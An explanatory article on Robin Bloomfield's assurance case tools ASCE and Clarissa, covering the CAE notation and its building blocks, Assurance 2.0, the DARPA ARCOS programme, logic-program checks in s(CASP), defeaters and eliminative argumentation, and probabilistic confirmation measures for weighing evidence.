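# Robin Bloomfield's tools for assurance cases: ASCE and Clarissa

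## Assurance cases, ASCE and the Clarissa project

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security. The engineers responsible for the system usually write it, and regulators or independent assessors read it before deciding whether to allow a stated use. A case about safety is usually called a "safety case". UK rules already required explicit safety cases for military systems, offshore oil, rail, civil aviation and nuclear plants when Emmet and Cleland wrote *Graphical Notations, Narratives and Persuasion* (2002).

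Robin Bloomfield has worked on assurance cases for more than three decades, as a founder of the London consultancy Adelard and as a professor at what is now City St George's, University of London. This work has produced two tools. ASCE, the Assurance and Safety Case Environment, is Adelard's commercial software for editing and managing assurance cases. Clarissa, a tool suite built on ASCE, adds logical, semantic and probabilistic analysis.

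### Prescribed process and argued claims

Certification has more often worked by prescription. DO-178C, the guideline for aircraft software, sets out what a developer must do and what records to keep, and it demands more where a failure would be more dangerous. A developer who shows compliance gets approval, on the assumption that software made this way is safe enough. In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues (2023) grant that this approach has a proven track record and that everyone knows which criteria to meet, but they object that it is hard to judge how much confidence compliance justifies. They add that developers do not see the reasons behind the prescriptions and regulators know much less about the design than the developers do, so new development methods are slow to gain acceptance.

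In an assurance case, the developer instead names the property that matters and argues for it directly. In *Application of a Commercial Assurance Case Tool to Support Software Certification Services*, Emmet and Guerra (2005) thought that prescription works well in stable fields with long experience of good practice, while explicit goals suit fields where technology changes fast. A developer can also combine the two approaches, since "the software satisfies DO-178C" can itself be a claim in a case.

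Adelard and City developed the notation Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) to set out these arguments. It draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s distinguished a claim from the facts offered for it and from the warrant that connects the two. Claims in CAE are statements about the system or its surroundings that can be true or false. Argument steps link each claim to the claims below it, and evidence such as a test report sits at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the main alternative, has a similar structure but uses the terms goals, strategies and solutions.

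Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the Californian research institute SRI International, use a small example about software testing. It comes from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), and in outline it looks like this:

- Top claim: the overall test process is sound.
  - Side claim: the three sub-claims below cover every threat to the soundness of the process.
  - Sub-claim: the test oracle, meaning the method for judging whether a test result is correct, is sound.
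    - Evidence: a record of extensive validation of the oracle against the previous version of the system.
  - Sub-claim: the test procedure is sound.
  - Sub-claim: the tested software is the actual software.

In a finished case, the side claim and the other two sub-claims would also have evidence beneath them. A hurried author would leave out the side claim. Without it, the three sub-claims only suggest that the test process is sound, because there might be a fourth threat that nobody listed. Once the side claim is included and supported by something like a hazard analysis, the sub-claims entail the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first kind of step inductive and the second deductive. The evidence about the oracle has a different weakness, because it concerns an older version of the system. The diagram is still well formed, so a person has to notice the problem.

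Authors of CAE cases once had a free hand in how they built an argument step. Bloomfield and colleagues at City and Adelard reviewed real cases from the defence, medical, financial and nuclear sectors and found that five kinds of step could express most of what was in them. They called these building blocks:

- Concretion replaces a claim with a more precise and measurable one. "The software is correct" becomes "the software satisfies DO-178C".
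- Substitution replaces a claim about one object or property with a claim about an equivalent one. A claim that tests achieved a demanding level of code coverage can stand in for a claim that the code has no unreachable parts.
- Decomposition derives a conclusion about a whole from claims about its parts. If every sub-system has a property, the system has it.
- Calculation works out one value from others. The average time to fetch data from a database follows from the chance that the data is in the cache and the time a fetch takes when it is not.
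- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence to the claim it directly supports. A test report supports the claim that the system met a given number of successive demands without failure.

Each block has a place for a side claim, which an author using decomposition needs in order to justify that the list of parts is complete and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. Some properties do not carry over. For example, two programs that never hang when run separately can hang when run together, because each waits for the other.

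### ASCE since 2002

Bloomfield spent eleven years at the Central Electricity Generating Board, then the state electricity utility, working on control and safety systems for nuclear power stations. He founded the consultancy Adelard in 1987 and became a professor at City, University of London in 2000, but he spends most of his time at Adelard, according to the university's profile *Professor Robin Bloomfield*. Adelard is now part of NCC Group, a cybersecurity company.

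Adelard was offering ASCE commercially by June 2002, under its original name, the Adelard Safety Case Editor. The first release had probably come earlier, between 1998 and 2002, since Emmet and Cleland mention early versions with primitive printing and a first implementation written specifically for the notation in Adelard's 1998 safety case manual. Adelard had made the tool for its own consultants, because safety cases written in a word processor were cumbersome and the argument tended to get lost in the volume of paper.

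Emmet and Cleland designed ASCE to let users break the rules of the notation while they worked, and to report violations when they asked for a check. The early checks looked for claims with no support, diagrams with more than one top-level goal, and circular arguments. Users soon built networks of several hundred boxes. A safety case for a whole aircraft could take 50 person-years over two or three years, so the tool also needed ways to hide finished branches and show only part of a case.

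By 2005 the product had its present name, ASCE, and Emmet and Guerra called it a "flexible graphical hypertext system". Each box on the diagram opened a structured document with links to other boxes, files and web pages. Users could extend ASCE with plugins and define new notations through schemas, which are files that list the permitted kinds of box and link and the rules for checking them.

One of these plugins implemented the building blocks. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015) describes how it worked. After the user picked a block, the plugin searched the top claim for the name of the object, then drafted the sub-claims, argument and side claim. The user could choose an informal or a more mathematical wording for the side claim and could edit everything. If the structure changed later, the plugin regenerated its own text and kept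 the user's changes. The team used the prototype and the method on several projects, including draft guidance for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in a master's course at City. They reported that the blocks were useful but did not compare cases written with and without them.

Adelard released ASCE 5, rebuilt on Microsoft's .NET framework, in April 2020. ASCE 5.1 followed in October 2022 with a new schema, ASCAD 2.0. According to Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3* (2022), the schema lets ASCE check that argument steps follow the building blocks. It also adds boxes for comments and for defeaters, which are recorded doubts about part of a case. In August 2024 Adelard published an extension interface, a set of definitions and guidelines for users writing their own plugins and schemas. Adelard's *News* page has entries from 2026 but lists no later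 release.

### What ASCE automates

The checks on structure have grown stricter since 2002. In the 2015 plugin, a claim could connect only to an argument, only one argument could support each claim, and each argument needed at least one sub-claim or item of evidence beneath it. Nothing could be placed beneath evidence. One item of evidence could support several arguments, so a case is often not strictly a tree. For Assurance 2.0 cases, Varadarajan and colleagues list further errors that ASCE reports, including missing side claims, missing evidence boxes, incomplete attributes and unresolved defeaters.

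They also write that ASCE "ensures" that arguments are valid and sound, which is too strong by their own definitions. An argument is valid when its steps fit together logically, and software can check much of this. Soundness also requires the steps and the evidence to be true or well justified, and Varadarajan and colleagues leave that judgment to human evaluators. ASCE can report missing evidence but can't assess the quality of the evidence provided.

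Much of ASCE's everyday value lies in keeping track of documents. A large case draws on test results, hazard logs and design files that keep changing after the author has cited them. ASCE handles this with what Adelard calls Dynamic Narrative Regions. The author selects a passage or table in a source document, and ASCE brings it into the case along with a checksum, a short code computed from the content. ASCE can later check the source again, and if the codes differ, the passage has changed. In Emmet and Guerra's example, someone issuing a software certificate checks every linked passage before publication. If nothing has changed since the last review, the certificate stands. Otherwise, an impact analysis lists the claims that depend on the changed passages, and a reviewer decides whether those claims still hold.

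A separate comparison tool shows changes to the diagram and text between two versions of a case, which helps an auditor who has already read the earlier version. Adelard's current product page describes a summary of changes where the user chooses which updates to accept. Teams can assign tasks inside the case, such as a request for missing evidence, and keep reviewers' comments next to the boxes they concern. ASCE produces reports in Word, PDF or interactive HTML and can bundle a case with its supporting files for an audit.

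### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020 because they thought existing practice was too slow and not rigorous enough. Developers saw assurance as a costly obstacle to innovation, to be added after the design work. Assurance cases had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems, but Bloomfield and Rushby had seen them work poorly for newer ones, notably autonomous systems that depend on machine learning.

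Their remedy was more rigour, which they admit sounds like the wrong way to speed anything up. They expected it to help for two main reasons. An author choosing from five blocks wastes less time wondering how to continue than one who can write anything. And when every step has to be deductive, a gap in the reasoning shows up as a side claim that someone must support, so reviewers know where to look.

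A design in its early stages cannot support a complete deductive argument, so Bloomfield and Rushby accept inductive steps at that stage and suggest that tools attach a "something missing here" side claim to each one. The claim has no evidence, so it stays on the diagram as a reminder until someone deals with the gap. They supported the approach mostly with practical experience, reporting some success in training groups of engineers and managers. They planned to evaluate it in industry and in a US military research programme called ARCOS.

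### ARCOS and the Clarissa team

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification of Software) because certification could not keep pace with the amount of software the department uses. DARPA's *ARCOS* page gives two reasons for this. First, human evaluators face more evidence than they can absorb, and they interpret vague requirements differently. Second, there is no trustworthy way to evaluate a component once and reuse the result, so evaluators examine it afresh in every system that contains it. The programme aimed to automate the evaluation of evidence so that certifiers could quickly determine whether a system's risk is acceptable. It funded work on generating evidence, curating it, and building and assessing assurance cases.

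Clarissa belonged to the last of these. The name stands for Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance. In a presentation of the same title, Varadarajan, Rushby and colleagues (2024) place it in the programme's Technical Area 3. Work began around 2021. Honeywell held the main contract and SRI was a subcontractor, according to the title page of Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby's *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024).

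Adelard brought ASCE to the project, and Bloomfield led the company's work on tool support. Rushby, at SRI, had developed the method with him. Gopal Gupta of the University of Texas at Dallas had helped create s(CASP), the logic-programming engine that Clarissa uses to answer queries about a case. Honeywell Aerospace, where Srivatsan Varadarajan works, had experience of aircraft certification as a developer. The team tried the tools on ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot, and built much of the argument from theories, which are reusable parts of a case.

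### Availability and uptake

Adelard describes ASCE as the most widely adopted commercial software for safety and assurance cases. The 2023 Clarissa paper repeats this description, but several of its authors work for Adelard. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, says only that ASCE "claims to be" the most widely adopted in its list *Tools* (2025), which also names competitors such as NASA's AdvoCATE and the web-based NOR-STA. The best independent support comes from *Resolute* (2014), a paper about another assurance case tool, which calls ASCE the most widely used commercial tool at the time but gives no figures. A review, *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), includes ASCE among the tools in published research. These sources don't establish which tool leads the market now.

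There is better evidence that large organisations have relied on ASCE. The UK Ministry of Defence renewed its contract for three years in March 2019. *MOD Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S) renew commitment* (2019), an announcement by the vendor, Adelard, says that most of the ministry's air teams used ASCE, for aircraft including the Typhoon, Apache and Chinook, and that its weapons teams used it to prepare the submissions a weapon needs before it can enter service.

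Clarissa is much newer than ASCE. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* web page at SRI directs readers to Adelard for the combined Clarissa/ASCE tools. Standard ASCE 5.1 already includes the building blocks and defeater boxes through the ASCAD 2.0 schema. Vanderbilt University has opened a public portal for tools from the ARCOS programme, but its announcement, *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*, does not name the tools.

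The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has shown the most visible outside interest. It gave the Clarissa team a regulator's perspective during ARCOS and launched the HARDENS research project, in which engineers used formal verification to develop a reactor protection system. Bloomfield's talk *Assuring Transformative Technologies* describes how the project used Assurance 2.0 and Clarissa to write the assurance case. In the longer term, the NRC wanted to know whether such methods could give enough assurance without diverse redundancy, which means adding a second system of different design in case the first fails.

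In March 2024 Adelard held a workshop near Washington to gather views for further NRC-sponsored research, this time on an assurance case framework for digital control systems in US nuclear plants. The framework could build on the results of ARCOS. Adelard invited the nuclear industry and NRC staff in its notice for the *Safety Assurance Case Workshop* (2024). Half of the four-hour session was for participants to explain what they needed and what would stop them from adopting the method.

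## Building a case from reusable parts and checking its meaning

The Clarissa team's main worked example is an assurance case for ArduCopter, the open-source autopilot. The software flies a battery-powered drone on surveillance missions without a pilot, inside a boundary the operator sets before the flight. Varadarajan and colleagues wrote their case about the safety-critical part of the software, which another group in the ARCOS programme had implemented and formally verified.

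The top claim is that the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment. Three claims support it, taken from an approach called Overarching Properties, which in 2023 was gaining recognition from the US Federal Aviation Administration as another way to show compliance. The intent claim is that the requirements describe the behaviour people want, and the correctness claim is that the code meets those requirements. The innocuity claim is that the software has no unacceptable effects, and it relies on formal analyses showing that no known hazards or vulnerabilities are present.

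### Theories

People writing assurance cases often work out a small theory as they go along, such as a list of everything that could undermine a test campaign. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended writing these theories separately, so that specialists can review each one properly and people can reuse it in other cases. Varadarajan and colleagues compare a theory to a function in a computer program, which a programmer defines once and calls with particular values.

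The innocuity branch uses a theory called the "Theory of Static Analysis of Code". Static analysis means examining code without running it. The theory's top claim, which has six variables, is that static analysis with tool T shows that code C, which is of type X (source or binary) and belongs to component S, has property P in environment E. The sub-claims and evidence beneath it are described in the same general terms, so the theory doesn't mention drones.

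To apply the theory to ArduCopter, the author replaces T with the Checker Framework (a static analysis tool), C with the ArduCopter code and X with "binary", then fills in the rest. ASCE can generate the matching structure in the main case. In the theory, an evidence box is only an obligation to supply a certain kind of evidence. In the ArduCopter case, the author attaches analysis results to it. The author also has to justify using the theory for this case, because a good general account of static analysis can still be unsuitable for a particular claim.

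A theory can also have preconditions, which are claims that must hold before anyone applies it. Another of the team's example theories covers MC/DC, a demanding form of code-coverage testing. Its precondition is that the tests based on the requirements are complete and cover all the requirements.

Theories also come with defeaters, which record the usual doubts about a technique. For static analysis, an obvious one would be that the tool misses some faults. When ASCE generates the sub-case, it adds these defeaters, and the author must either refute each one with evidence or accept it and justify the residual risk. The full ArduCopter case used four theories. The team recorded further defeaters throughout the case, mostly about weak justifications or missing evidence.

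Varadarajan and colleagues hope that authorities will "pre-certify" well-established theories, which would spare reviewers from examining the same reasoning in every case. That approval could cover only the general reasoning, so a reviewer of the ArduCopter case would still have to check whether the analysis covered the version of the code that will fly.

### Generating a case and keeping it current

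The team also built a synthesis assistant that can assemble larger parts of a case. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues list its five inputs in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*: a top claim in formal notation, a description of the system and its documents, a set of theories, possible defeaters and the available evidence. The assistant uses the theories as rules for developing the argument below the top claim. It produces candidate cases, each with a diagram and a prose summary.

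Bloomfield's *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (2024) calls the assistant a research tool and leaves experts to select and edit its output. The assistant could generate every case that meets some constraint, so that the author can choose the cheapest or the easiest to understand. It could also point out evidence that isn't used to support any claim. In the HARDENS reactor study, ten generic theories were enough to explain the core of the case. Bloomfield expects reviewers of such cases to spend less time on individual steps and more on whether the theories are valid and relevant and whether the tools can be trusted.

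Synthesis matters most for software that changes every week, since nobody can rewrite a large case by hand after each update. To support this, the team connected its tools to ETB2, the second version of the Evidential Tool Bus framework. ETB2 came from DesCert, a separate ARCOS project by SRI, Honeywell and the University of Washington. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, describe the project as focused on the assurance-driven development of new software. ETB2 tracks which files each tool reads and produces. When a file changes, ETB2 reruns the tools that depend on that file.

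The team tried this on a simulated update that made the software depend on log4j, a widely used logging library with a known security vulnerability. It went as follows:

1. ETB2 detected the change in the source code and reran the Checker Framework, followed by the security analysis.
2. The new results showed that the code no longer had one of its required security properties.
3. Other ARCOS tools stored the new evidence and recorded what had changed.
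4. The synthesis assistant generated a small defeater case and attached it to the claim that had relied on the lost property.

The engineers would then see a red box at that claim on the diagram. They would still have to decide whether to remove the library, repair the code or change the claim. The approach also depends on some tool in the chain detecting the problem. If the Checker Framework had missed the flaw, the case would not have changed.

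### From sentences to a logic program

ASCE's structural checks don't depend on what the words in the boxes mean. To check meaning, Clarissa needs the claims in a form that software can process. Fully formal notation would be hard to write and review, so the team kept each statement in English and had the author record an object, a property and an environment beside it. For ArduCopter's top claim, C29, the object is the ArduCopter software, the property is "fit for purpose" and the environment is the intended one.

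If a statement has several objects and properties, the author also records which properties apply to which objects. For example, high-level and low-level requirements might both need to be consistent and verifiable, while only the high-level ones need to be traceable to the design.

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues reported in *Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)* (2023) that users had to enter all this by hand. By the following year the team had added open-source language models to ASCE that could extract the three parts from the English text, though they described this support as limited in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). In a May 2024 talk, Bloomfield reported an accuracy of about 96% on anonymised claims based on real cases. The failures included claims that were too generic to translate without more context, and translations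 that elaborated on the original.

At that rate, a case with 300 claims would have about a dozen faulty translations. They could be hard to notice, because the reviewer reads the English while the engine checks something slightly different. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but the team does not seem to have published a newer figure or described how the feature works today.

Once the author has recorded the three parts, ASCE exports the case as a logic program. Claims and side claims become predicates, which are statements about objects that can be true or false. Arguments become rules, evidence becomes facts, and the top claim becomes a query. Leaving out the English descriptions and a field for theories, the rule for C29 looks like this:

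```
claimStmt(c29, [arducopter_software],
          [fit_for_purpose], [arducopterEnv]) :-
    claimStmt(c30, [arducopter_software],
              [possess_overarching_properties], [arducopterEnv]),
    side_ClaimStmt(s30, [overarching_properties],
                   [explored_as_means_of_compliance], [arducopterEnv]),
    claim([arducopter_software], [fit_for_purpose], [arducopterEnv]).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas between conditions mean "and". So C29 holds if the software has the overarching properties (C30), if those properties have been explored as a means of compliance (S30), and if the statement in the last line holds. By default, ASCE exports that last statement as a fact, so only C30 and S30 remain to be proved. They have their own rules, and the chain continues down to the evidence.

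The side claim in this rule, that people have explored the overarching properties as a means of compliance, looks rather weak because it doesn't obviously guarantee that software with those properties is fit for purpose. The engine accepts the step anyway because the author wrote it as a rule, so a reviewer has to decide whether the step is good enough.

### Running a query

The user starts the analysis from within ASCE, which passes the program to s(CASP). The engine starts at the query and works downwards to find a proof. If it succeeds, it returns a justification tree in which C29 holds because C30 and S30 hold, C30 holds because of the claims below it, and so on. The tree contains only the parts of the case that bear on the query, and the user can browse it as a web page. If the proof fails, the user runs the negated query, and the resulting tree shows why the claim could not be established.

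Classical negation, written with a minus sign, requires a proof that a statement is false, whereas negation as failure, written `not`, requires only that the engine finds no proof that the statement is true. If an assurance case contains nothing about whether a security assessment is finished, `not process_complete(security_assessment)` succeeds because there is no proof of completion. But `-process_complete(security_assessment)` fails because there is no proof that the assessment is unfinished.

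Negation as failure is useful for finding gaps, and the team was exploring it as a way to identify defeaters automatically. Classical negation suits firm restrictions. For instance, if someone attaches a defeater to a claim, the exported rule also requires the defeater to be false.

### Six properties

Murugesan and colleagues use these queries to check six properties of a case. Two of them need little beyond the case and its theories. The most basic is indefeasible justification, meaning the top claim follows from the arguments and evidence and no unresolved defeater remains. For ArduCopter, the user runs C29 as a query, and if it fails, the negated query lists the defeaters responsible.

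The check for correct use of theories compares each application with the theory's definition. The properties must match, and each object must be of the right type. In the static analysis example, the Checker Framework can be used as the tool only if the author has declared it to be a tool.

For the remaining four, someone has to write rules about the field first:

- Consistency means that no two statements conflict. The engine has no way of knowing that "has no vulnerabilities" conflicts with "has residual security risks" until a person adds a rule to that effect.
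- Adequacy means that a claim has all the support it should have. One ArduCopter rule covered the claim that requirements testing conformed to DO-178C. It required evidence that the tests covered the requirements, that they passed and that they achieved structural coverage of the code. Another rule required all three overarching properties, and the team showed how s(CASP) would report that the software lacked the property "innocuous".
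- Completeness means that everything of a certain type has a certain property. The ArduCopter rule was that every assessment must have the property "process complete".
- Compatibility of theories means that the theories in a case can be used together. DO-178C has levels from E to A, with A the most demanding. An ArduCopter rule reported a conflict if the case combined a theory for testing requirements at level C with a theory for code coverage at level A.

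The completeness check failed, and s(CASP) traced the failure to the security assessment, which lacked the property "process complete". This has at least two possible explanations. The assessment might have been unfinished, or someone might have finished it and forgotten to record the property. The reverse mistake is more worrying, because the case would have passed if an author had entered "process complete" for an assessment that nobody had carried out.

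In all six checks, the engine tests only the vocabulary and rules that people have entered and has no access to the drone. Once someone has written good rules, though, the team can rerun them on every new version of a large case, which human reviewers would find tedious.

### Graydon's objections

In 2015, several years before Clarissa, Patrick Graydon questioned the idea of formalising assurance arguments. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, he surveyed twenty papers that proposed it, including earlier work by Bloomfield and by Rushby. None offered substantial evidence that formalisation helps, or even that it addresses a problem that occurs in practice.

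Graydon's main argument concerns the kinds of mistake people make. A formal fallacy is a flaw in the structure of an argument, which software can detect. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. Graydon illustrates this with a short logic program. From the facts that banks are adjacent to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, the program proves that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. The proof is logically valid, but a person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings.

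Greenwell and colleagues reviewed three safety arguments and found 45 fallacies of seven kinds. The most frequent were using the wrong reasons for a claim (16) and using language ambiguously (10). Graydon judged that none of the seven kinds was strictly formal.

Rushby had suggested that machine checking would let experts concentrate on the parts that need human judgment. Graydon replied that this division doesn't work well, because a reviewer often can't tell whether a premise is acceptable without seeing how the formal part uses it. Formalisation also takes effort, and it may exclude managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who don't read formal logic. If they misunderstand the argument as a result, the system could be less safe. Graydon proposed experiments, such as timing reviewers with and without automatic checks and testing how well different readers understand formal and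 informal versions of an argument.

The Clarissa team does not appear to have published a direct reply, but Bloomfield and Rushby planned to evaluate Assurance 2.0 along lines that Graydon had suggested in a later paper, from 2020. Clarissa's design addresses part of the criticism. The English text stays in the case, so readers don't need to know logic, and domain rules let the engine catch some mistakes that depend on meaning. For example, an adequacy rule could detect missing evidence, which accounted for five of the 45 fallacies.

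The central objection still applies, because a rule catches only the kind of omission that its author thought of, and the engine can still produce a wrong result when two people use one word for different things. Authors using Clarissa are supposed to define their objects and types in advance, which should make such confusion less likely, but someone must first notice that the word is ambiguous.

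### Evaluations and rival tools

Murugesan and colleagues report "positive feedback" from authors and evaluators on case studies in avionics and nuclear reactors. They don't say how many people took part, how much time the tools saved or how many errors they found. The team's papers refer readers to a final ARCOS report for details. In 2024 they listed it as due to appear shortly, but no public copy seems to be available. The team appears to have published only one measured result, the 96% figure for translation, which covers one step of the process. The lack of any figure for time saved is a serious gap in a programme about rapid certification.

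The HARDENS study, as Bloomfield described it in May 2024, can't fill this gap. It demonstrated theories and synthesis but left out the export to a logic program. The team had to reconstruct the designers' reasoning afterwards, and where the project had left instructions for producing evidence, the team assumed someone could follow them. Bloomfield said the study was not meant to judge whether the system would be acceptable.

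Other tools have similar aims. AdvoCATE, from NASA's Ames Research Center, creates arguments in Goal Structuring Notation by filling in reusable patterns with data about a system. Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* describes how users can also query an argument and verify some of its properties, and reports the tool's use on real projects with unmanned aircraft. AACE, the Automated Assurance Case Environment, is a newer tool for aerospace certification. *Trusta* (2023) combines formal methods with large language models.

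In their paper on continuous assurance, Varadarajan and colleagues compare Clarissa with AdvoCATE and AACE. They judge that Clarissa and AACE both generate cases better than AdvoCATE and define the meaning of argument steps more precisely. They also think Clarissa handles defeaters better than the other two and has more advanced logic. They developed one of the three tools themselves, and they compared features but did not report a trial of all three on the same system.

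Murugesan and colleagues describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first attempt to automate the semantic analysis of assurance cases. It checks more than earlier work did, but people had already attached machine-readable meaning to assurance cases. Graydon's survey covers a 2014 proposal by Denney, Naylor and Pai to add structured data to the boxes of an argument, so that a user could, for example, view only the parts that trace back to unlikely but catastrophic hazards.

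## Recording doubts and measuring confidence

A query in s(CASP) can find only the problems that someone has written a rule for. Clarissa lets developers and reviewers record other doubts by adding a red oval to the diagram. The oval can point to a claim, an argument step, an item of evidence or another red oval, and its text can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here".

Someone then has to investigate the doubt. If they find it unfounded, they dismiss it. Otherwise they refine it into a defeater with a more specific claim, such as "the justification for this step is inadequate", and record the investigation in a sub-case beneath it. The team often uses "defeater" for both, because a doubt is a defeater without a sub-case.

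### Resolving a defeater

In the software testing example, the evidence for the test oracle came from the previous version of the system. A reviewer could point this out in a defeater. If a sound sub-case supports the objection, Bloomfield and colleagues call the defeater sustained, and the developers have to change the argument and sometimes the system. They might validate the oracle again on the current version. They can then mark the defeater as addressed, after which Clarissa treats it as a comment.

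If the defeater is a false alarm, the developers refute it with evidence that contradicts it, or with a second defeater aimed at the first or at part of its sub-case. The original argument then stands. Developers can keep the refuted defeater on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt finds the answer. Some people would rather leave it out of the finished case. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague, Shankar, who holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". The tool can therefore show or hide defeaters.

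Developers can also accept a defeater as a residual risk. For example, a system may tolerate two faults, and experience may suggest that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, grade such risks by likelihood and consequences. Developers have to remove or reduce significant risks. Minor risks are tolerable individually but can add up. Ten static analysis warnings that depend on human review might be acceptable, for instance, but not a hundred. Negligible risks, such as warnings about coding style, don't matter even in large numbers. Clarissa can report how many defeaters fall into each grade, but people assign the grades.

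Clarissa treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, because a defeater can record the reason for an objection. It has no tick box for a step that someone has checked, so a step nobody has read looks the same as one that several experts have approved. Counting defeaters doesn't solve this, since an author can raise easy objections and answer them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording a reason for each defeater, especially when someone dismisses it.

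### Arguing by elimination

Most defeaters are exploratory, meaning they call something into question without necessarily contradicting it. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to. If the claim is "the system is safe", the exact defeater is "the system is unsafe", and refuting one establishes the other. Clarissa doesn't detect whether two English sentences are opposites, so the user has to select an option to mark the defeater as exact.

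With exact defeaters, an author can build a case by eliminative argumentation, which means starting from "the system is unsafe", listing the reasons that might be true and refuting each one. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting all the reasons it might be false. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein turned it into a method of assurance, and engineers have used it on real systems, including the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Supporters like the method because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Bloomfield and Rushby still prefer a positive argument for the main case, with defeaters to challenge it.

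Eliminating doubts works only if someone has thought of them all. In 2024 the Clarissa team still relied on people to propose defeaters, but other researchers have tried using language models. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most of these attempts use eliminative argumentation, and in one, researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo formal rules describing it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls this work promising but says it covers a limited range of defeaters and relies on human judgment. GPT-4 Turbo is far weaker than current models, so coverage may well have improved. But a longer list of defeaters isn't necessarily better, because someone has to answer each one. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to sort good suggestions from bad ones.

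### True, false and unsupported

Clarissa's validity check starts at the bottom of the case and works upwards, giving each claim one of three marks. "Unsupported" means that the argument for a claim is incomplete or that an open defeater affects it. Bloomfield and colleagues set out these rules:

| Part of the case | Mark |
|---|---|
| Assumption | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
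| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | False |
| Claim about what somebody measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the measurement means | True, unsupported or false if people judge that the evidence strongly supports it, is neutral or strongly contradicts it. The claims beneath must be true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim above any other ordinary step | True if all sub-claims and the side claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
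| Claim above an "or" decomposition | True if the side claim and at least one sub-claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim affected by an exploratory defeater | Unchanged if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim under an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's mark, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

A false sub-claim doesn't make the claim above it false. Suppose an argument uses "the tests achieved full coverage" to support "the code has no unreachable parts". If coverage was incomplete, the second claim might still be true, so Clarissa can conclude only that it is unproven.

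The rule for measured claims tests only whether evidence is present, not how good it is. A test report for the wrong version of the software would therefore pass the validity check unless a reviewer noticed the error and attached a defeater.

The team's accounts differ on how much of this the software does. In 2023 Varadarajan and colleagues wrote that they had extended the tools to reason about false claims and several levels of defeater. In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that the implementation did not support such reasoning at the time. The rules can run as a logic program in s(CASP).

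### Is the light OK?

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has just installed a light. The top claim, "Light is OK", rests on three sub-claims: the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A side claim is that nothing else needs considering. All four have support, so Clarissa marks the top claim true.

A reviewer then attaches an exploratory defeater to the side claim, on the grounds that the argument has missed some cases. Each part might work now but fail soon. The defeater's sub-case is an "or" decomposition, since one early failure would be enough to confirm the objection. Clarissa works through it as follows:

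1. The evidence shows that the bulb is an LED. This is enough to support "Bulb has long life", so Clarissa marks that claim true.
2. "Bulb has long life" is an exact defeater of "Bulb is OK now but soon wears out", which becomes false.
3. Nobody has investigated whether the switch or wiring will fail soon. Both of those claims are unsupported.
4. None of the three possible failures is true, so the reviewer's defeater is unsupported.
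5. An unsupported defeater is enough to make the side claim unsupported, and the top claim becomes unsupported too.

The electrician hasn't shown that the light will fail, but the top claim has lost its support because the argument doesn't cover the future. The remedy is to define "OK" as working now and for some stated period, then add a branch about future failures.

Suppose the electrician went on to refute early failure of the switch and the wiring. All three possibilities would then be false, but the rule for an "or" decomposition, read literally, never marks the claim above it false. The reviewer's defeater and the top claim would therefore both stay unsupported. The rule is cautious because refuting every reason on a list settles the matter only if the list is complete. But this creates a difficulty for eliminative argumentation, which works by refuting such a list. Bloomfield and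 Rushby do let people manually mark a defeater as addressed, with an explanation, once they are satisfied.

### Weighing evidence

The two kinds of evidence claim in the table are easy to confuse, and an accurate measurement can be misinterpreted. For example, during the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, so the fuselage seemed to need it more. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engine needed the armour, because planes with heavy engine damage had not returned and were missing from the figures.

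To judge whether evidence supports an interpretation, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest confirmation measures. High confidence in a claim isn't enough, because people may have been just as confident before they saw the evidence. Clarissa mainly uses two measures, where C is the claim, E is the evidence and P(C|E) is the probability of the claim given the evidence:

- Keynes = log [P(C|E) / P(C)]. This measures how much the evidence raises confidence in the claim. It comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who proposed it in 1921.
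- Good = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]. This measures how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking codes during the war.

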